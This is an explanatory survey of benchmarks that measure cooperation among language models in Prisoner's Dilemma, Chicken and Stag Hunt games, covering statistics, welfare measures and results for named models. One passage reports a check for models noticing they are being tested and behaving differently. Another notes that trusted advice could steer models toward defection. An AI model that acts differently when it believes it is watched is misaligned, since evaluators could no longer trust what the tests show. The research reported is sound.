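|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes in five groups and nobody does in the other five | 50% | 50% | 50% |
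| Two members contribute in every group | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Half the players defect in both cases. The evenly split groups never reach the worst outcome, but they never succeed either. The same disagreement is milder in Chupilkin's three-player games. All three players attacked at once in 33 of 80 games, but peace, which required all three to hold back, failed in 65.

### Sampling error

Twenty games of ten rounds produce 200 results, but they are not independent. If both players defect in round two and keep defecting, the last eight rounds only repeat that result. A common correction divides the total number of rounds by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of rounds in each game and r is the correlation between rounds of the same game. If r is 0.5, the 200 rounds give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin of error on a rate of 50% grows from 7 points to 16. If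 each game has the same outcome in every round, the 200 rounds give only as much information as 20 independent ones.

Researchers do not always make this correction. Tonini and Galke ran five tournaments for each model and condition, with one model playing all six participants. In one condition, they put Qwen3's cooperation rate at 22% over all rounds (95% confidence interval 20% to 23%) and 27% over first rounds (20% to 34%). The first-round interval is as wide as it would be if the 150 first-round choices in the five tournaments were independent. The interval for all rounds is as narrow as a few thousand independent choices would make it. But the players carried their plans from one match to the next, so their choices were not independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger in both cases.

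A simple remedy is to count each game once, as Chupilkin does. Another is to keep the rounds but treat each game as a block. For sequences of ten choices, *Do Language Models Mix?* uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole sequences at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate each time to see how much it varies.

One-shot games have the same problem when a researcher sends one prompt many times. For 65 of 72 prompts in the matching role, Gemma 4 chose the same action in all 40 of its replies, so the last 39 added very little information. A researcher would learn more from new wordings or stories. Cobben and colleagues asked 13 models about 278 of their stories five times each, and on average 92% of the results for a story matched its most common result. From this they estimate a standard error of 0.7 points for a model's overall score. That estimate covers the effect of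 repeating the same questions, but a different set of stories could change the score by more.

Measuring a rare event takes many more games than measuring a common one. Claude Sonnet never attacked in Chupilkin's 20 basic games. If it had a 5% chance of attacking in each game, there would still be no attacks in 20 games 36% of the time. At 15%, this would happen only 4% of the time, so zero attacks in 20 games is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n games without an event is 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 games. The limit applies only to the situation tested. When Chupilkin added a third player, 6 of Sonnet's 20 games ended in an attack.

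The same arithmetic applies to the crash benchmark. In Chicken with P = −10, drivers who followed the mixed equilibrium would get through 20 games without a crash 87% of the time, so a clean record over 20 games does not show unusual caution. It would take about 430 games without a crash to show that two players crash less often than equilibrium drivers. A single crash in 20 games is a rate of 5%, seven times the benchmark, but it would not prove recklessness, because equilibrium drivers would crash at least once in 20 games 13% of the time.

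## Weighing the damage

A pair of players can have half as much mutual defection as another pair and still earn less. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 both cooperate in 80% of games, for a combined 6 points, and both defect in the other 20%, for a combined 2. They average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 points a game. In another pair, both defect in only 10% of games, but one exploits the other in the remaining 90%, for a combined 5 points. This pair averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2, or 4.7 points a game.

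The welfare loss captures the difference. It is the best total available, W*, minus the total the players obtained, W. The best total here is 6, so the pairs lose 0.8 and 1.3 points a game. To compare games with different stakes, researchers can divide by the largest possible loss:

scaled welfare loss = (W* − W) / (W* − W_min)

where W_min is the lowest total in the game. The result is 0 when the players do as well as possible together and 1 when they do as badly as possible. The pairs score 0.2 and 0.325.

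In this game the players together lose 1 point from exploitation and 4 from mutual defection, so exploitation does a quarter of the damage. The proportion varies by game. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, they lose 4 points whether one or both defect. Exploitation can even be the more damaging outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a game with payoffs of 600, 500, 400 and 40, in which two defectors lose 200 points between them but a defector and a cooperator lose 360.

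Success rates can also be a poor guide to welfare when language models play. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for a small model, Qwen3-4B. In a public goods game with a target, its groups never succeeded, but they scored 72.7% on a normalised measure of total welfare. After the researchers optimised the model for group welfare, its success rate in a trust game barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.4%, while its welfare score fell from 93.5% to 60.1%.

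### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much worse off a game's players could be if they are selfish. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines it as the best total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the opening game, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the price of anarchy is 6/2, or 3. It would be 3 even for two players who always cooperated, because it depends only on the game's payoffs.

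If an experimenter adds 10 points to every payoff, for example as a fee for turning up, mutual cooperation brings 26 points in total and mutual defection 22, so the price of anarchy drops to about 1.18. The incentives have not changed, because a player still gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. If the experimenter instead subtracts 1 point from every payoff, mutual defection brings zero points and the ratio is undefined.

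The same paper proposes the selfishness level, which avoids this problem. It is the smallest share of the group's total that, given to every player as a bonus, makes the best outcome an equilibrium. With a share α, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6α by cooperating and 5 + 5α by defecting, so α must be at least 2. Adding 10 to every payoff does not change this minimum.

The price of anarchy also depends on which equilibria are counted. In Chicken with payoffs of 5, 3, −1 and 0, there are two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. One driver swerves in each, and counting only these gives a price of anarchy of 6/5. In the random equilibrium, each driver earns only 1 point on average, so including it raises the price of anarchy to 3. The Stag Hunt's price of anarchy is also 3, although its players can reach the best outcome without anyone acting against their own interest.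 *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) classifies a game with many steps as a social dilemma if its price of anarchy is above 1, but this test doesn't distinguish dilemmas caused by distrust from those caused by greed.

The price of anarchy measures the worst case, so actual losses can be much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) inverts the ratio and cites a proof that equilibrium bidding achieves at least 63.2% of the best total. The paper argues that markets of AI agents often have features that keep the real loss below the possible 37%, which might otherwise deter a company from running such an auction.

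### Total, worst-off and Nash welfare

Adding up payoffs ignores who gets them. Cobben and colleagues score each outcome of their games in three ways. Total welfare, which they call utilitarian, is the sum of the two payoffs. Worst-off welfare, or Rawlsian welfare after the philosopher John Rawls, is the lower of the two. Nash welfare is a product:

(r − r_min) × (c − c_min)

where r and c are the players' payoffs and r_min and c_min are the lowest payoffs each could get in the game. It rewards a high total but also an even split. The subtraction is needed because a plain product makes no sense with negative payoffs: two losses of 5 would multiply to a gain of 25. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that payoffs must be made positive before anyone calculates Nash welfare.

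| Game and outcome | Payoffs | Total | Worst-off | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken, both swerve | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Chicken, one swerves | 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken, crash | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation scores highest on every measure, but which failure is worse depends on the measure. Exploitation scores higher than mutual defection on total welfare and lower on the other two.

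The score also depends on whether researchers identify the worst-off player in each game or over the whole series. In the pair with 90% exploitation, the worse-off player averages 0.1 points over the series if the same player is always the victim. If they take turns, each averages 2.35. Scoring each game separately gives 0.1 in both cases, so a fair arrangement gets the same score as one in which the same player is always exploited.

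For each welfare function, Cobben and colleagues compute an "accuracy", the share of stories in which the two copies of a model reach the highest-scoring outcome. A pair that misses the best total by 1 point counts as a failure, just like a pair that crashes, so accuracy shows how often pairs miss the best outcome but not how much damage results.

The three functions pick the same best outcomes in 90% of the stories, and all the disagreements are in Chicken. When one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains T − R and the second loses R − S compared with both swerving. In 33% of the Chicken stories, as in the table, the two amounts are equal, so the total doesn't change but the payoffs become less equal. In another 6.1%, the gain is larger than the loss, so the total is highest when only one driver swerves. In the remaining 61%, it is highest when both swerve.

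Depending on the payoffs, Nash welfare can be higher when both drivers swerve or when only one does. If T is 6, R is 3, S is 1 and P is −10, and each payoff is measured from P, two swerving drivers score 13 × 13, or 169, while one who swerves and one who goes straight score 16 × 11, or 176. The worst-off measure is always higher when both swerve, because R is above S in every game of Chicken.

Averaged over the models, accuracy in Chicken is 77% for both total and worst-off welfare, but individual models differ. Grok 4.1 Fast scores 54% on total welfare and 40% on worst-off welfare, because one copy went straight while the other swerved in 39% of its games. This happened in 1% of games for Claude 4.5 Opus, which scores 92% on total welfare and 97% on worst-off welfare. Claude loses marks on total welfare when both copies swerve in stories where one should have gone straight.

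### Indices of the game

People defect more in some Prisoner's Dilemmas than in others, so a defection rate partly reflects the payoffs the researcher chose. In 1967 the psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed an index of how favourable a game is to cooperation:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

This is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the full range of payoffs. It lies between 0 and 1 and is 2/5 in the opening game.

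A single number can't distinguish between incentives, so the economist Friederike Mengel used three in a 2018 meta-analysis. Temptation, (T − R)/T, is greed as a share of the highest payoff. Risk, (P − S)/P, is fear as a share of the payoff for mutual defection. Efficiency, (R − P)/R, is the share of the cooperative payoff that players lose if both defect. Adding a constant to the payoffs changes all three, as it does the price of anarchy.

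| Measure | Opening game | 10 added to every payoff | Every payoff multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare loss from mutual defection | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Scaled welfare loss from mutual defection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Price of anarchy | 3 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Selfishness level | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperation index K | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Temptation | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Risk | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

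The cleanest early test of K on people is *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016). In it, 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each made one choice for real money. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, and only R varied.

| R | K | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.17 | 23% |
| $4 | 0.33 | 34% |
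| $5 | 0.50 | 51% |
| $6 | 0.67 | 60% |

Cooperation rose with K, and so did people's guesses about how many others had cooperated. But raising R makes cooperation both more efficient and less tempting to abandon, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. The kind of game also changes at the lowest value of R, $3. A defector and a cooperator then get $8 between them and two cooperators get only $6, so someone who wanted the highest total would not want both players to cooperate.

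Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, varied all the payoffs. They gave 62 Nottingham students 15 games and told them no results until the end. Cooperation ranged from 37% to 77% across the games. Its rank correlation was 0.82 with K, but higher with efficiency alone, at 0.92. The correlation with temptation was −0.27, which could easily be chance with 15 games, and the correlation with risk was zero.

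K alone does not explain how often students cooperated. Three of these games had a K of about 0.5, yet 55%, 60% and 76% of students cooperated. In the game with 76% cooperation, mutual defection paid only 20 pence, compared with £5 for mutual cooperation. In the game with 55%, mutual defection paid £4.80 and mutual cooperation paid £10.80.

For their 2024 paper, Gächter and colleagues designed eight games that combined a high or low value of each of Mengel's indices. A group of 162 students and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each played all eight games. Another 1,609 workers played one game each.

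| Effect on cooperation of raising an index by 0.1 | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | −4.1 points | −5.1 points | no clear effect |
| Risk | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Efficiency | +2.5 points | +1.5 points | +1.8 points |

Efficiency was the only index that mattered in all three groups. Temptation mattered only to people who played several games, and Gächter and colleagues suggest that the changes from one game to the next drew their attention to it. If so, a researcher who shows the same people many payoff tables may be creating part of temptation's effect.

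The design doesn't fully separate efficiency from fear. To keep risk constant as a percentage, the researchers had to double P − S whenever they doubled P, so players also had more points to fear losing in the less efficient games. But this probably explains little of the result. When P − S rose from 220 to 360 points with the other indices held constant, cooperation fell by 5 percentage points among students and 2 among workers who played all the games, and rose by 3 among workers who played only one.

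These results conflict with Mengel's meta-analysis of 73 games, in which higher risk went with less cooperation and temptation had no effect. When Gächter and colleagues kept only the 36 games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total, the effect of risk was no longer statistically significant. However, the smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect.

K also predicts cooperation in the eight games, but only loosely. Across the 24 average rates from the three groups, a rise of 0.1 in K was associated with about 3 percentage points more cooperation, and K accounted for 26% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation comes from who was playing, since more workers than students cooperated in all eight games.

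It is therefore hard to judge a player by a defection rate without knowing the rate for other players in the same game. In one of the 15 games the Nottingham students played, 63% defected, and in another, 23% did. A player who defected half the time would have been more cooperative than average in the first game and much less cooperative than average in the second.

### When payoffs are only ranked

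Many descriptions of a game, including Cobben and colleagues' stories, only rank the outcomes by each player's preference. A ranking is enough to identify a dominant choice, an equilibrium without random choice or a mutually destructive outcome, since these depend only on which outcomes a player prefers to others. Calculating the welfare loss, the price of anarchy, the indices or the crash rate in a random equilibrium requires more than a ranking.

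Ranks don't show whether exploitation lowers the players' total. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player's defection from mutual cooperation lowers the total from 6 to 5. Changing the 5 to a 9 keeps the order the same, but the defection then raises the total to 9. Treating ranks as payoffs creates false precision. If the outcomes in Chicken are scored from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, the drivers' total is always the same whether one or both swerve, and a crash is only one point worse for a driver than swerving alone.

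Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 invent payoffs for their stories. To test how much these numbers mattered, they replaced them a thousand times with random numbers ranked in the same order and scored the models' choices again. The outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of the replacements in Chicken and never in the other games. Scores fell by 8 points on average, entirely because of Chicken, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The Prisoner's Dilemma was stable partly because the researchers allowed only replacements in which mutual cooperation still had the highest total.

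Adding payoffs also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. If one player's payoffs in the opening game are multiplied by 10, that player still has the same reasons to defect. But the total is now 33 when both cooperate and 50 when that player exploits the other, so exploitation appears to be best for the group. Mutual cooperation still has the higher Nash welfare, 90 compared with 0, because multiplying one player's payoffs by 10 multiplies the product for every outcome by 10. In 85% of Cobben and colleagues' stories, the payoffs are exactly symmetric between the two players, so weighting them equally is reasonable if the invented numbers are themselves reasonable.

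### Rare catastrophes

A very rare disaster can have a large effect on an average. Suppose a game of Chicken has payoffs of 5, 3 and 0 as before, but each driver loses 1,000 points in a crash. Two cautious drivers both swerve in 999 games out of 1,000 and crash in the other. Their average total is 0.999 × 6 − 0.001 × 2,000, or about 4. In another pair, the same driver always swerves and the other always goes straight, for a total of 5. This second pair has the higher average, even though it never reaches the best total of 6 and the cautious pair reaches it 99.9% of the time.

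A test of ordinary length would probably miss this. In 300 games, the cautious drivers have a 74% chance of never crashing, which would give them an average of 6 instead of the true average of 4. A single crash would lower their average to about −0.7. Even 300 games without a crash would be compatible with a crash rate of up to about 1%, at which crashes would lose them an average of 20 points a game.

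A worse disaster can reduce average losses, because players may become more careful. In the Chicken game with T = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, lowering each player's score for a crash from 0 to −10 cuts crashes in the random equilibrium from one game in four to one in 144. The pair's total score is the same whether one driver or neither goes straight, so only crashes cause a loss, and the pair's average loss falls from 1 point a game to about 0.17. If the crash score is −1,000, they crash about once in a million games and lose an average of 0.002 points a game. The average loss grows with the size of the disaster only if some crashes have causes that the stakes don't affect, such as a misread instruction.

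The scale of the payoffs can also understate how bad a catastrophe is. Cobben and colleagues limit payoffs to between −10 and 10. Their accuracy measure weights every story equally, although GPT-5.1 rated 6.3% of the stories 9 or 10 on a ten-point severity scale. With a crash at −10, the cautious drivers average 5.97 points and easily beat the pair in which one driver always yields. They fall behind only if each driver loses more than about 497 points in a crash.

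## Single encounters

Researchers often compare language models' results with an average human cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, but human rates vary widely. Charness and colleagues and Gächter and colleagues found rates from 23% to 77% by changing only the payoffs. A 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies found an average of 47%, with individual results from 5% to 97%. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that men and women cooperated equally often on average, but women cooperated more than the average man when the risk of cooperating alone was low and less when it was high.

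People who defect do not necessarily reason better than people who cooperate. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, participants with higher cognitive skills cooperated more often, even though they expected less cooperation from everyone else. Cooperators also expected more cooperation than defectors did.

Chicken and the Stag Hunt have no such standard figure. The nearest results for the Stag Hunt come from the pre-emptive strike game, in which between 19% and almost half of the players struck. For Chicken, Oprea and colleagues studied Hawk-Dove players who could keep changing their choices, so the results don't show how often strangers who meet once would crash.

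### From GPT-3.5 to recent models

Early tests suggested that language models were more cooperative than people. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people and finds that this comparison is the only one on cooperation with a clear figure for both.

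More recent models behave very differently when they see only the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. Five of them defected almost every time in four one-shot dilemmas. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Its cooperation may not have been goodwill, since in some replies it correctly identified the dominant action and then split its probability between both actions to "stay unpredictable".

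Two of the four dilemmas require more thought than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other player receives the lower price minus $2. Naming $5 is never better than naming $4, and against a partner who names $5, naming $4 brings $6 instead of $5. Once both players have ruled out $5, they can rule out $4 and then $3 by the same reasoning, so both name $2 when they could have had $5 each.

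In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the returns. Sharing is a dominated choice for the second player. The first player does better by investing if the second will share, so they have a selfish reason not to invest only if they predict that the second won't. The recent models defected in these games too, so they didn't need a dominant action to reach the selfish outcome.

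Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues reran the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with nine mostly newer models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). Eight defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o was again the exception.

Tewolde and colleagues instruct every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defects is following its instructions. The results are therefore weak evidence that models have become more selfish since GPT-3.5. The results also differ greatly when the same dilemma comes with a story.

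### High-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues built their 1,535 stories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of 1,612 entries as involving several parties whose choices affected each other. It matched each of these to the games that might fit, about three per entry, and wrote a story for each of the 1,816 pairs. It then graded the stories for realism and for whether they described the intended game. The researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

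| Game | Stories | Pairs that reached the best total |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% |
| All | 1,535 | 61% |

No Conflict is a check that the models understand the task, because one action is best for both players whatever happens.

GPT-5.1 wrote the stories, graded them and then took the test, which is a reason for suspicion and makes the other checks important. A computer program confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order in 1,530 stories, but it did not check the text, which was all the models read in the main test. Two members of the research team read 30 stories without seeing the payoffs and tried to name the game. They gave the same answer for 26, which shows that the games are usually recognisable, although the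 sample is small.

Models may also behave well because they notice they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had a second model check 2,666 samples of reasoning for signs of this, and found them in nine. But they had only summaries of the reasoning for half of the ten models, and a model could notice a test without writing that down.

The paper's percentages count joint outcomes, although its abstract and the caption of its main results refer to "actions". The 47% for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the share of stories in which both copies cooperated. Counted individually, copies cooperated in roughly 57% of cases.

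This matters when comparing models with people, because the 37% for people counts single choices. If people who cooperate 37% of the time were paired at random, both would cooperate in only 14% of games. The comparable figures are 57% for the models and 37% for people, so using 47% for the models makes them look only slightly more cooperative. Even the comparable figures come from different games, since nobody gave the stories to human players.

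The averages also cover very different models. In this table, the crash figures are upper limits, because they include stories with unreadable replies.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect | Chicken: both swerve | Chicken: crash (at most) | Stag Hunt: both hunt the stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 1% | 97% | 2% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 6% | 90% | 2% | 84% |
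| GPT-4o | 79% | 5% | 91% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 4% | 68% | 15% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 9% | 94% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 14% | 92% | 5% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 21% | 97% | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 20% | 59% | 16% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 27% | 93% | 1% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 40% | 27% | 42% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 53% | 95% | 3% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 51% | 36% | 37% | 38% |
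| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 76% | 79% | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 65% | 93% | 1% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 91% | 40% | 21% | 20% |
| Average | 47% | 32% | 77% | 10% | 57% |

Some of the low scores reflect unreadable answers. Qwen3 30B reached the best total in 33% of all stories but in 43% of those with readable answers, which implies that about a quarter of its stories had an unreadable reply.

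Models that look alike in the Prisoner's Dilemma can differ in the Stag Hunt and Chicken. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both rarely achieved mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepSeek also avoided hunting the stag, yet it nearly always swerved in Chicken. Its choices fit a simple rule of avoiding the action that could lead to the worst payoff: cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, hunting the stag in the Stag Hunt and going straight in Chicken. Gemini 3 Flash usually hunted the stag, so this rule doesn't explain its defections. Qwen3 8B hunted the stag just as often but frequently went straight in Chicken, which looks more like boldness than caution.

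Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how well its pairs do. When they asked models to name the type of game in each story, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 91% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 11% of the time, worse than guessing among six types. Both cooperated in about three quarters of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude's cooperation could be a deliberate sacrifice, but Llama's probably was not, because it seldom identified the game as a dilemma.

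The written reasoning of four models gives some hints about their motives. A focus on maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common when the pair missed the best total than when it reached it, while concern for total welfare was 21 points less common. These associations may partly reflect differences between models, because the comparison pools models that reason and choose differently. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, mentioned total welfare most often and also scored highest. The associations also don't show that changing a model's reasoning would change its choice.

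### Taking the story away

The stories include people whose losses are not counted in the payoffs. In one, two psychiatrists are recruiting patients with mild cognitive problems for a drug trial, and each can explain the risks fully or rush patients into signing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the psychiatrists, since each looks best by rushing while the other is careful, but rushing also harms patients. A model that explains the risks fully may be following medical ethics regardless of the effect on the colleague, yet the benchmark records its choice as cooperation.

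Cobben and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered. They first kept the stories and added the numerical payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of pairs that reached the highest total payoff fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including those in the GPT-5 family, barely changed for GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

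The researchers then removed the stories and left only the payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. Both copies defected in about 91% of these Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 32% when there was a story. Claude 4.5 Opus changed the most: its copies both cooperated in 98% of the stories, but both defected in almost all of the versions without one.

This largely reconciles the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were tested in both, and they defected almost every time when there was no story. Of the 14 models in the bare test, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B often cooperated. When GPT-4o played a copy of itself, both defected in about 30% of games and both cooperated in about 29%, which matches its roughly even split in CoopEval. The bare version gave models nothing to consider except the payoffs, so an instruction to maximise one's own points is probably not needed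 to produce defection.

Teo suggests instead that models recall the textbook solutions to famous games from their training data. This would predict near-total defection in the bare Prisoner's Dilemma. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet could identify most of the games in the stories and still cooperated, so recognising a game does not always lead a model to play the textbook answer.

Removing the story did not lead models to play the equilibrium in every game. In bare Chicken, the share of pairs that reached the best total rose by 2 percentage points on average, and the share that reached an equilibrium fell by 3. In most pairs, both copies still swerved, although either would have gained by going straight. Grok 4.1 Fast became safer, with pairs reaching the best total in 92% of bare games, compared with 54% of stories. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken has no dominant action for models to find.

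Some of the defection in the bare games may not reflect any reasoning about payoffs. Llama 3.2 3B defected in almost every bare Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also never reached the best outcome in the bare No Conflict games, though it always did in the story versions. A model that always picked the same label would produce results like these. Position affects other models too. In the pure coordination games, pairs did 10.5 points worse on average when the options were shuffled separately for each player, because many had been matching by choosing the first option.

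### Contracts, mediators and messages

Both benchmarks also test ways of getting models to cooperate, but they use the same names for different methods. Cobben and colleagues add a few sentences to each story. In their "contract" version, the other party has signed a binding agreement to take the action that is best for the pair, but the model has not. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes fear as a reason to defect but leaves greed.

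Tewolde and colleagues define a contract as an agreement about payments. Each model proposes one, the models vote, and the winning proposal takes effect only if every player accepts it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator t points. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − t for defecting. Against a defector, a player gets t for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the dominant action, so even a completely selfish player should cooperate.

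The stories and CoopEval also use different kinds of mediator. In the stories, a respected mediator recommends the cooperative action to the model. The recommendation changes no payoffs, and the model can ignore it. In CoopEval, a mediator is a published plan that chooses actions for any player who delegates to it. For example, the plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 when the other player also delegates.

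| | Cobben and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | the other party must cooperate | players agree on payments that depend on their actions |
| Mediator | recommends cooperating | acts for players who delegate |
| Without help | 62% of pairs reach the best total | score of 0.07 |
| With a contract | up 3 points | score of 0.80 |
| With a mediator | up 31 points | score of 0.70 |

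The scores in the last column are average payoffs across four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate.

The mediator's large effect in the stories would surprise a game theorist, because advice gives a selfish player no reason to change. The effect probably measures how readily models follow a trusted recommendation. That readiness could be useful in practice, but someone who wanted models to defect could presumably give them advice too. Cobben and colleagues also tried penalties for breaking an agreement and payments from the other party for cooperating. Both change the incentives and are closer than the "contract" version to what Tewolde and colleagues call a contract.

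In Chicken, assurances that the other player would swerve increased crashes from 6% to 38% with the contract text and to 26% with a message. The 38% is unrealistic because each copy read that the other was bound to swerve, but neither was bound in its own version of the story. A real contract of this kind would leave at least one driver unable to go straight, so these crashes could not happen. The message result is more realistic, because two drivers could each announce that they will swerve and then both go straight, trying to take advantage of each other.

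CoopEval shows that a contract can be effective without treating the players equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest.

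Under contracts and mediators, the models' stated reasons showed hardly any more concern for others. The most common were still maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. So a model can go from almost always defecting to cooperating most of the time while pursuing the same instructed goal.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a market in which users gradually abandon models that earn little for models that earn more. With no contract or mediator, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because cooperative models such as GPT-4o earned less and lost their users. With either one, cooperating earned models more, so it became more common and the average score rose to nearly 1.

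Reputation helped much less. In this test, models met a new partner each round and could see how that partner had behaved before. The average score was 0.32, and it dropped to 0.23 when models could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. Models were less willing to cooperate with someone who had cooperated in the previous round than with someone who had no record at all. In theory, however, enough information about past behavior can sustain cooperation among selfish players.

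### Signals that the other player is similar

Telling a model that the other player makes decisions as it does can also change its choice. Kundu and colleagues gave models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

Selfish reasoning can produce such a switch if a model treats the score as evidence about what the other player will do. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the model with probability b, and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating brings an average of 2b and defecting brings 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. Kundu and colleagues found that most models that calculated an average reasoned this way. A few assumed instead that the other player would either make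 the same choice, with probability b, or make the opposite one. Cooperating still brings 2b, but defecting brings b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b, so cooperating is better only when b is above three quarters.

The other three models did not follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%, and tended to reason that its choice could not affect the other player's. Some philosophers make the same objection to cooperating with an exact replica. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it returned to full defection as the score rose further. GPT-4o both cooperated and defected at every score. Each model gave only ten replies at each score, so small differences between neighbouring scores could easily be due to chance.

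Some models cooperated much less when the same information came as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in the public goods game, which has more than two players. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Many models also responded to the score even when it was meaningless. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to others. People can make a similar mistake. In a study the paper cites, they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

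To get more realistic similarity scores, the researchers compared how models answered the same questions. Pairs achieved about 72% of the possible gain from mutual cooperation when the score came from moral dilemmas or personality questions. They achieved less than 2% when it came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, because their answers rarely agreed. But when models judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on that exam, they gave much higher scores, and the share rose to 62%.

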